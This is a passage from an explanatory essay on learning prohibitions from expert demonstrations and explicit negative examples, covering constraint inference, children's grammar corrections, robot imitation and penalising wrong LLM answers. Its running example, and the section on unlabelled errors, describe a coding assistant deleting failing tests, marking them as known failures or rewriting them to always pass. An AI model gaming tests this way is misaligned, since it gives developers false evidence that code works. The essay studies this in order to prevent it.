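
If r′(x) isn't zero, λ can't be zero either, so c(x) must be zero, meaning the expert has reached the limit. Zhang and colleagues train the network to satisfy an approximate form of these conditions.

They report that their method recovers constraints better and leads to safer behaviour than existing methods that learn from fixed data, in simulations that include complex robots. It still depends on the learned model, because if the model wrongly predicts that a path would have earned more, the network may learn to treat that path as forbidden when it is only inefficient. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) takes a different approach to the problem, based on Q-learning.

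### When the assumed goal is wrong

All these methods treat a detour as a sign of a prohibition, but an expert may take a detour because they want something the assumed goal leaves out. In the example with three responses, suppose ten programmers all choose the thorough repair because it will save work later, while the assumed goal counts only the time spent now. The algorithm first bans deletion, which multiplies the likelihood of the ten recordings by about 57,000. It then bans quick repairs, which multiplies the likelihood by a further 500,000, so the false ban appears to have even stronger support than the real one.

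If the assumed goal gave the thorough repair three extra points for the work it saves, the model would predict that programmers choose the quick repair 12% of the time when deletion is banned. The quick repair's absence from ten recordings would then favour a ban on it by only 3.6 to 1. More recordings can't correct a wrong assumed goal, because each thorough repair adds to the evidence for the false ban.

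One solution is to learn the goal from behaviour in a setting without the constraint, as Scobee and Sastry did with walks through the empty space. A company could use recordings of programmers working before their team adopted its rules about tests. This works only if the programmers' goals stayed the same. Many prohibitions are also too old or too widely shared for such recordings to exist.

Another approach is to infer the goal and the constraints together. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) does this for experts who want different things but obey the same rules. In its test, simulated travellers crossed a six-by-six grid. One type preferred grass, the other preferred rocks, and neither could enter water. A learner that expected everyone to prefer grass might conclude that some of the grass was forbidden, because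 the travellers who preferred rocks avoided it.

The algorithm received 20 paths, ten from each type, without labels for type. It repeatedly estimated the type behind each path, adjusted each type's preferences and added forbidden cells that made the paths more probable. It correctly marked the water as forbidden. Although it modelled the types' different goals, it also marked several ordinary cells that neither type had visited, because it had too little data.

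Inferring both also makes it harder to tell a prohibition from a strong dislike. The algorithm estimated preferences for types of ground, including water, so a strong enough dislike of water would have produced much the same paths as a ban. Chou and colleagues assume a known cost partly to avoid this ambiguity. The difference matters when the stakes change. A programmer who dislikes deleting tests might still do it to meet an important deadline, while one who considers it forbidden would not.

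### One careless demonstration

Under Scobee and Sastry's formula, a single violation reduces a constraint's likelihood to zero. If 999 programmers repair the code and one carelessly deletes a failing test, the algorithm can't learn the ban on deletion. It may learn a weaker rule, such as a ban that applies only to certain projects. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge this limit and suggest relaxing it in future work.

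Later methods only partly relax the assumption that the expert never breaks a constraint. Chance constraints allow for risk, but not for an expert who deliberately enters a forbidden place, because the permitted probability of a violation has to be at least as high as that of the riskiest action in the recordings. Anwar and colleagues describe soft constraints, which assign a cost to each violation and keep the expected total within a budget. However, they restrict their own work to hard constraints, where the budget is zero.

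Chou and colleagues deal with a different kind of imperfection, in which the expert obeys the rules but doesn't find the lowest-cost path. In a test with human drivers in a simulator, they treated a path as certainly unsafe only if its cost was less than 90% of the cost of the driver's path. Between 90% and 100%, the assumed probability that the path was unsafe fell steadily from 1 to 0. This weighting prevents small inefficiencies from turning into firm prohibitions, but the method still treats every place the driver went as safe.

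The likelihood can allow for real violations, as the earlier calculation for absences did. Suppose experts forget a rule in 1% of sessions and then act as if it didn't exist, and the rule forbids behaviour that would otherwise have a 40% probability in each session. Each session that obeys the rule then multiplies the likelihood of the rule, relative to no rule, by 0.99/0.6 + 0.01, or 1.66, and each violation multiplies it by 0.01. With one violation in ten sessions, the evidence is almost neutral. With one in 20, it favours the rule by about 150 to 1. The learner can therefore recover from a careless demonstration, but it needs an estimate of how often experts forget.

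### Options the expert didn't have

An expert can pass up a reward only if they could have obtained it. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they notice only its bright packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper, larger packet will conclude that the shopper likes bright packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

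Freedman and colleagues measured the effect of such mistakes with simulated people on grids that contained lava. They ran 24 trials for each kind of mistake and calculated regret, the reward a robot lost by misjudging the person's options. The median regret was zero for every kind, so most mistakes did no harm. Average regret was highest, at 2.06 with a maximum of 24.7, when the robot wrongly believed that the best path was available to the person and also didn't know about some of the person's real options. When the robot only overestimated the options, the average was 0.23. When it overlooked some real options and imagined others, but the person could still take the best path, the average was almost exactly zero.

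In the worst cases, the person chose the best of several bad paths, but that path was the worst of those the robot assumed were available to the person. The robot then inferred that the person wanted to walk through as much lava as possible.

These experiments inferred rewards, but constraint inference can go wrong in the same way. For example, the programmers' software might have prevented them from deleting tests, which is one of the innocent reasons for an absence. The model in the table would still predict that they delete 67% of failing tests, so ten repairs would look like strong evidence for a ban. A precise account of the goal makes this error worse because the absence is then less likely under the model.

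Scobee and Sastry count both prohibited and impossible behaviour as constraints. In their example of a car, the speed limit and the engine's maximum acceleration are both constraints. A learner driving the same car can treat the two alike, but a learner with a more powerful engine still needs to obey the speed limit and has no reason to copy the slower acceleration.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should assume a person had many options, because this makes the worst kind of mistake less likely. That advice may not suit constraint inference, where a learner that assumes the expert had an attractive option that wasn't available can wrongly infer that the option is prohibited. Assuming too few options makes the learner miss real prohibitions. For example, if its model leaves out the option of deleting a test, it won't infer a prohibition from the fact that programmers never deleted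 one.

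## Deciding when to collect explicit negative examples

Inferring from recordings that deleting a failing test is prohibited requires assumptions about how often experts would do it if they saw nothing wrong with it, what they were trying to achieve and which options they had. Asking an expert directly avoids most of these assumptions. The expert can also say that deletion is acceptable, which recordings without deletions can never show, because the absence of a behaviour can only count against it.

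Asking an expert whether a missing behaviour is wrong costs money, and someone has to think of the question. The answer is useful only if it is reliable and the learner can tell what it refers to. Researchers have studied both conditions in parents' responses to children's errors.

### Whether parents correct children

Brown and Hanlon (1970) compared parents' explicit approval and disapproval with the grammar of what their children had just said, and found no connection. Parents responded to whether the child's statement was true or sensible. *Negative Evidence on Negative Evidence* (Morgan, Bonamo and Travis, 1995) later analysed transcripts that include an exchange in which a child says "Mama isn't boy, he a girl" and the adult replies "That's right."

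In *Brown & Hanlon revisited*, Hirsh-Pasek, Treiman and Schneiderman (1984) returned to the question with 40 mothers and their children, ten pairs from each of four age groups. According to Morgan and colleagues, this was the first of several studies to suggest that adults do respond differently to errors, though less openly. If a child says "See ball", an adult is more likely to answer with a corrected version, such as "See the ball". After a correct sentence, adults more often repeat it exactly or continue the conversation.

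Chouinard and Clark (2003), in *Adult reformulations of child errors as negative evidence*, argue that children can recognise when adults are correcting their sentences by rephrasing them. The adult is checking what the child meant, so the two sentences have the same meaning, and any difference in form shows the child where the error was. They followed five children aged two to four, three learning English and two learning French. Adults rephrased sentences with errors significantly more often than they repeated correct ones. They rephrased errors in pronunciation, word forms, word choice and sentence structure at similar rates, and did so more often with younger children, who made more errors.

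The children noticed the corrections. They sometimes repeated the corrected part or said "yeah" before continuing, and they objected when the adult had misunderstood them. This is good evidence that they were paying attention, but a child can repeat a correction and still make the same error the next day.

Even an explicit correction can fail. *A multiple process solution to the logical problem of language acquisition* (MacWhinney, 2004) retells a conversation published in 1966, in which a child said "Nobody don't like me" and the mother told the child to say "Nobody likes me". They went through this eight times. When she asked the child to listen carefully, the child answered, "Oh! Nobody don't likes me", having noticed the "s" but missed the double negative.

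Morgan and colleagues tested whether parents' rephrasing reduces children's errors. They used transcripts of three children, Adam, Eve and Sarah, and began with nouns such as "cat" that need an article in English. The children used these nouns more than 9,000 times and left out the article nearly half the time. The researchers also studied errors with auxiliary verbs in questions, such as "What that can do?" They then checked whether children whose parents rephrased more of these errors made fewer of them between two and twelve weeks later.

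More rephrasing was instead followed by less grammatical speech. We would expect the opposite if children used the new versions as corrections, though this doesn't show that rephrasing does harm, since parents may rephrase more when a child is going through a difficult stage. If children don't use them as corrections, one reason may be that adults also rephrase correct sentences. A parent may answer "He turned the light on" with "Yes, he turned on the light", and a child who treated that as a correction would reject good English.

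Marcus (1993), in *Negative evidence in language acquisition*, calculated that a child relying on such an unreliable signal would have to repeat a sentence word for word at least 85 times to be reasonably certain that it was ungrammatical. An invented example shows why the number is so large. Suppose a mother rephrases 35% of her child's incorrect sentences and 20% of the correct ones. Each rephrasing multiplies the odds that the sentence is wrong by only 1.75, and each reply without one reduces them by about a fifth. The child would have to say an incorrect sentence about 50 times, on average, before the mother's replies raised the odds that it was wrong by a factor of 20.

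Marcus adds that no kind of feedback reaches all children at all ages for all types of error. He also suspects that part of the pattern comes from how researchers classify replies. Parents rarely speak ungrammatically, so they rarely repeat a child's error word for word. Exact repetitions will follow correct sentences more often, even if parents pay no attention to the child's grammar.

The figure of 85 probably overstates the difficulty, because it treats each sentence separately. A child who pooled the replies to many similar sentences would need fewer repetitions of each one. A corrected version also contains more information than a signal that something is wrong. The other objections are harder to answer. Marcus concludes that children need internal mechanisms to unlearn their errors, and the ability to learn from what they never hear could be one such mechanism.

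### Showing a robot what to avoid

A machine learner doesn't have to work out whether a reply is a correction, because engineers can mark an example as negative and write a training procedure that uses the mark. *Ergodic imitation* (Kalinowska, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2021) does this with demonstrations of movement. The method measures the share of time each demonstration spends in each position. It averages these measurements over the positive demonstrations, then subtracts the negative demonstrations' measurements. A controller moves the robot so that the time it spends in each position matches the result as closely as possible.

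With positive demonstrations alone, a place the robot must avoid and a harmless place that nobody visited both score about zero. A negative demonstration lowers the score of the place to avoid and leaves the other score unchanged. Without negative demonstrations, telling the two places apart requires counting how often the demonstrators had the opportunity to visit each one.

The method's main test was to move a simulated cart so that a pole hanging from it swung upright and stayed there. In an earlier experiment, 24 beginners had each made 90 attempts of 30 seconds. For each person, Kalinowska and colleagues took three of the best attempts from the last 30 and three failures from the first 30. Nobody had set out to demonstrate a failure, so these negative examples required no extra work from the participants.

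Controllers trained on both good and failed attempts kept the pole upright for longer than those trained on good attempts alone (p < 0.001), and for longer than the beginners themselves had. One controller trained only on failures also got the pole upright, after about 20 seconds. However, the combined training used six attempts per person, while the example of positive-only training used three, so some of the benefit could have come from having more data.

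A test with a simulated robot arm is fairer in this respect. The arm had to wipe a table without hitting an object on it. The researchers trained it on five positive demonstrations, on two negative ones, or on three positive and two negative, and ran each version ten times. The positive-only version sometimes hit the object. The negative-only version rarely did, but it left much of the table unwiped. The combined version never failed, and in its median run it covered the whole table. It used as many demonstrations as the positive-only version but less recorded time, because the negative ones were about half as long. With so few demonstrations, though, the result may depend on which ones the researchers happened to record.

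Negative examples don't show the learner what to do instead, as the unwiped table illustrates. Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2025), in *No Experts, No Problem*, study a learner that has no expert recordings, only demonstrations of bad behaviour and a separate set of unlabelled recordings that may be good or bad. Their training objective follows the maximum entropy principle, which favours the least committed behaviour consistent with the evidence. They report that their method consistently did better than existing methods on standard tests.

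The unlabelled recordings presumably help by showing what else a learner could do. For a coding assistant, this approach would suit a company that has records of serious mistakes and thousands of unreviewed ordinary sessions. A person has judged each negative example to be bad, whereas GAIL and SPIN also treat the learner's good output as negative.

### Penalising wrong answers

Most training that penalises a language model's wrong answers also rewards its right ones, so it is hard to tell how much each signal contributes. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) separated the two by penalising wrong solutions to mathematical problems without rewarding correct ones. According to Cheng (2026) in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, this method matched PPO and GRPO, standard reinforcement learning methods that use both signals, on two sets of mathematical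 problems.

A model can improve by training against wrong answers because lowering the probability of one answer raises the total probability of the others. Suppose a model gives the right answer 50% probability and two wrong answers 30% and 20%. One training step of size 1 against the 30% answer reduces it to 12%. The right answer rises to 68%, and the other wrong answer stays at 20%.

Because of the squeezing effect, the gain goes mostly to the answer that is already most likely. If the right answer starts at 10% and the wrong ones at 30% and 60%, the same step reduces the right answer to 8% and raises the more common wrong answer to 81%. The model will then give that wrong answer often, and training will penalise it too. On average over the answers the model might give, the steps raise the right answer's score and lower those of both wrong ones.

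The average works out this way only if the checker catches every kind of wrong answer. If it never penalises the 60% answer, that answer gains more than the right one. Mathematical problems suit the method because a program can compare the final answer with a known solution. But if a coding assistant deletes a test, a program that only checks whether the remaining tests pass won't penalise the deletion.

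Cheng argues more broadly that prohibitions are a better basis for training than preferences. People's preferences depend on context and on many qualities at once, so no set of examples can specify them completely. Cheng describes prohibitions as separate and easy to check. Each added prohibition rules out some behaviour without permitting anything new, until nearly everything that remains is acceptable. The paper has no experiments. The failing test is a counterexample to part of the argument, because whether deleting a test is wrong depends on whether the feature it checks still exists. An assistant that did nothing would also obey every prohibition. Cheng accepts that prohibitions may not be enough to teach helpfulness, creativity or tone.

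The argument is more convincing as advice about what to ask reviewers. When people compare two answers, they sometimes prefer the one that agrees with the user over the correct one, and Cheng cites research showing how training can amplify this preference. Reviewers who have to say what is wrong with an answer are less likely to reward agreement by accident.

### Errors that nobody has labelled

The reviewer also needs to say which part of a session was wrong. Suppose an assistant renames a function and deletes a failing test, and the reviewer rejects the whole session. The assistant could learn to avoid renaming functions. Two sessions that differ only in the deletion, where the reviewer rejects only the one that includes it, would prevent this. A third session, in which the reviewer approves the deletion of an obsolete test, would help stop the assistant from learning never to delete tests.

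Explicit negatives cover only errors that someone thought of or that the learner made. An assistant that has learned not to delete failing tests could instead mark them as known failures, or rewrite them so they always pass. Both also produce a test run with no reported failures, and a reviewer who hasn't thought of them can't label them in advance. Gold's guarantee for labelled examples doesn't help, because it assumes every possible string eventually receives a label.

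A model can also learn the content it is penalised for. *LLMs Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text* (Roger, 2023) describes a training setup, designed to produce this effect, that made a small model 13% more likely than chance to produce passwords it had seen only as text to avoid.

### More recordings or a question

Suppose a company wants to know whether its assistant may delete failing tests. It can record experts handling more failing tests at $5 per recording, or pay an expert $50 for a considered judgement. The expert is right 95% of the time, whether or not deletion is acceptable, so they are 19 times as likely to call deletion wrong if it is unacceptable as if it is acceptable. The table shows how many recordings without a deletion would provide equally strong evidence.

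| Rate of deletion if acceptable | Failures without a deletion | Cost of recordings | Cost of one judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 28 | $140 | $50 |
| 1 in 100 | 293 | $1,465 | $50 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,943 | $14,715 | $50 |

The advantage of asking grows as the behaviour becomes rarer, because the price of the expert's judgement doesn't change.

Recordings have an advantage because the same set provides evidence about many behaviours. The earlier example had 10,000 acceptable behaviours and 100 forbidden ones, each with 300 opportunities, and about 590 never occurred. Asking the expert about all 10,100 would cost $505,000. If 300 recordings are enough to give every behaviour its 300 opportunities, they cost $1,500, and asking only about the 590 absent behaviours costs another $29,500.

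The expert would correctly reject about 95 of the 100 forbidden behaviours and wrongly reject about 25 of the 490 acceptable ones. About 80% of the resulting bans would be correct, compared with 17% if the company banned everything absent from the recordings. Here absence is too weak as evidence to justify a ban, but asking only about absent behaviours reduces the number of questions by 94%.

This kind of search is least useful for rare behaviour with serious consequences. Suppose the company is worried that the assistant might delete the only backup of a customer's database to free disk space. The opportunity arises in one session in 500, and programmers who saw nothing wrong with the deletion would do it only once in a thousand opportunities. In 10,000 sessions there would be about 20 opportunities, and finding no deletions would raise the probability of a ban from 50% to only 50.5%. Collecting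 3,000 opportunities would take 1.5 million sessions and, at $5 each, cost $7.5 million.

The company should ask about the backup directly, probably with more than one expert. If one expert says the deletion is acceptable, there is still a 5% chance that it isn't, assuming even odds at the start. With a possible loss of $1 million, the expected loss is $50,000 the first time the assistant deletes a backup. If three experts agree and their mistakes are independent, the expected loss falls to about $150, the same as the cost of the three judgements. The company should choose experts with different backgrounds because they are less likely to make the same mistake. Until they answer, the assistant can leave the backup alone and report that the disk is full.
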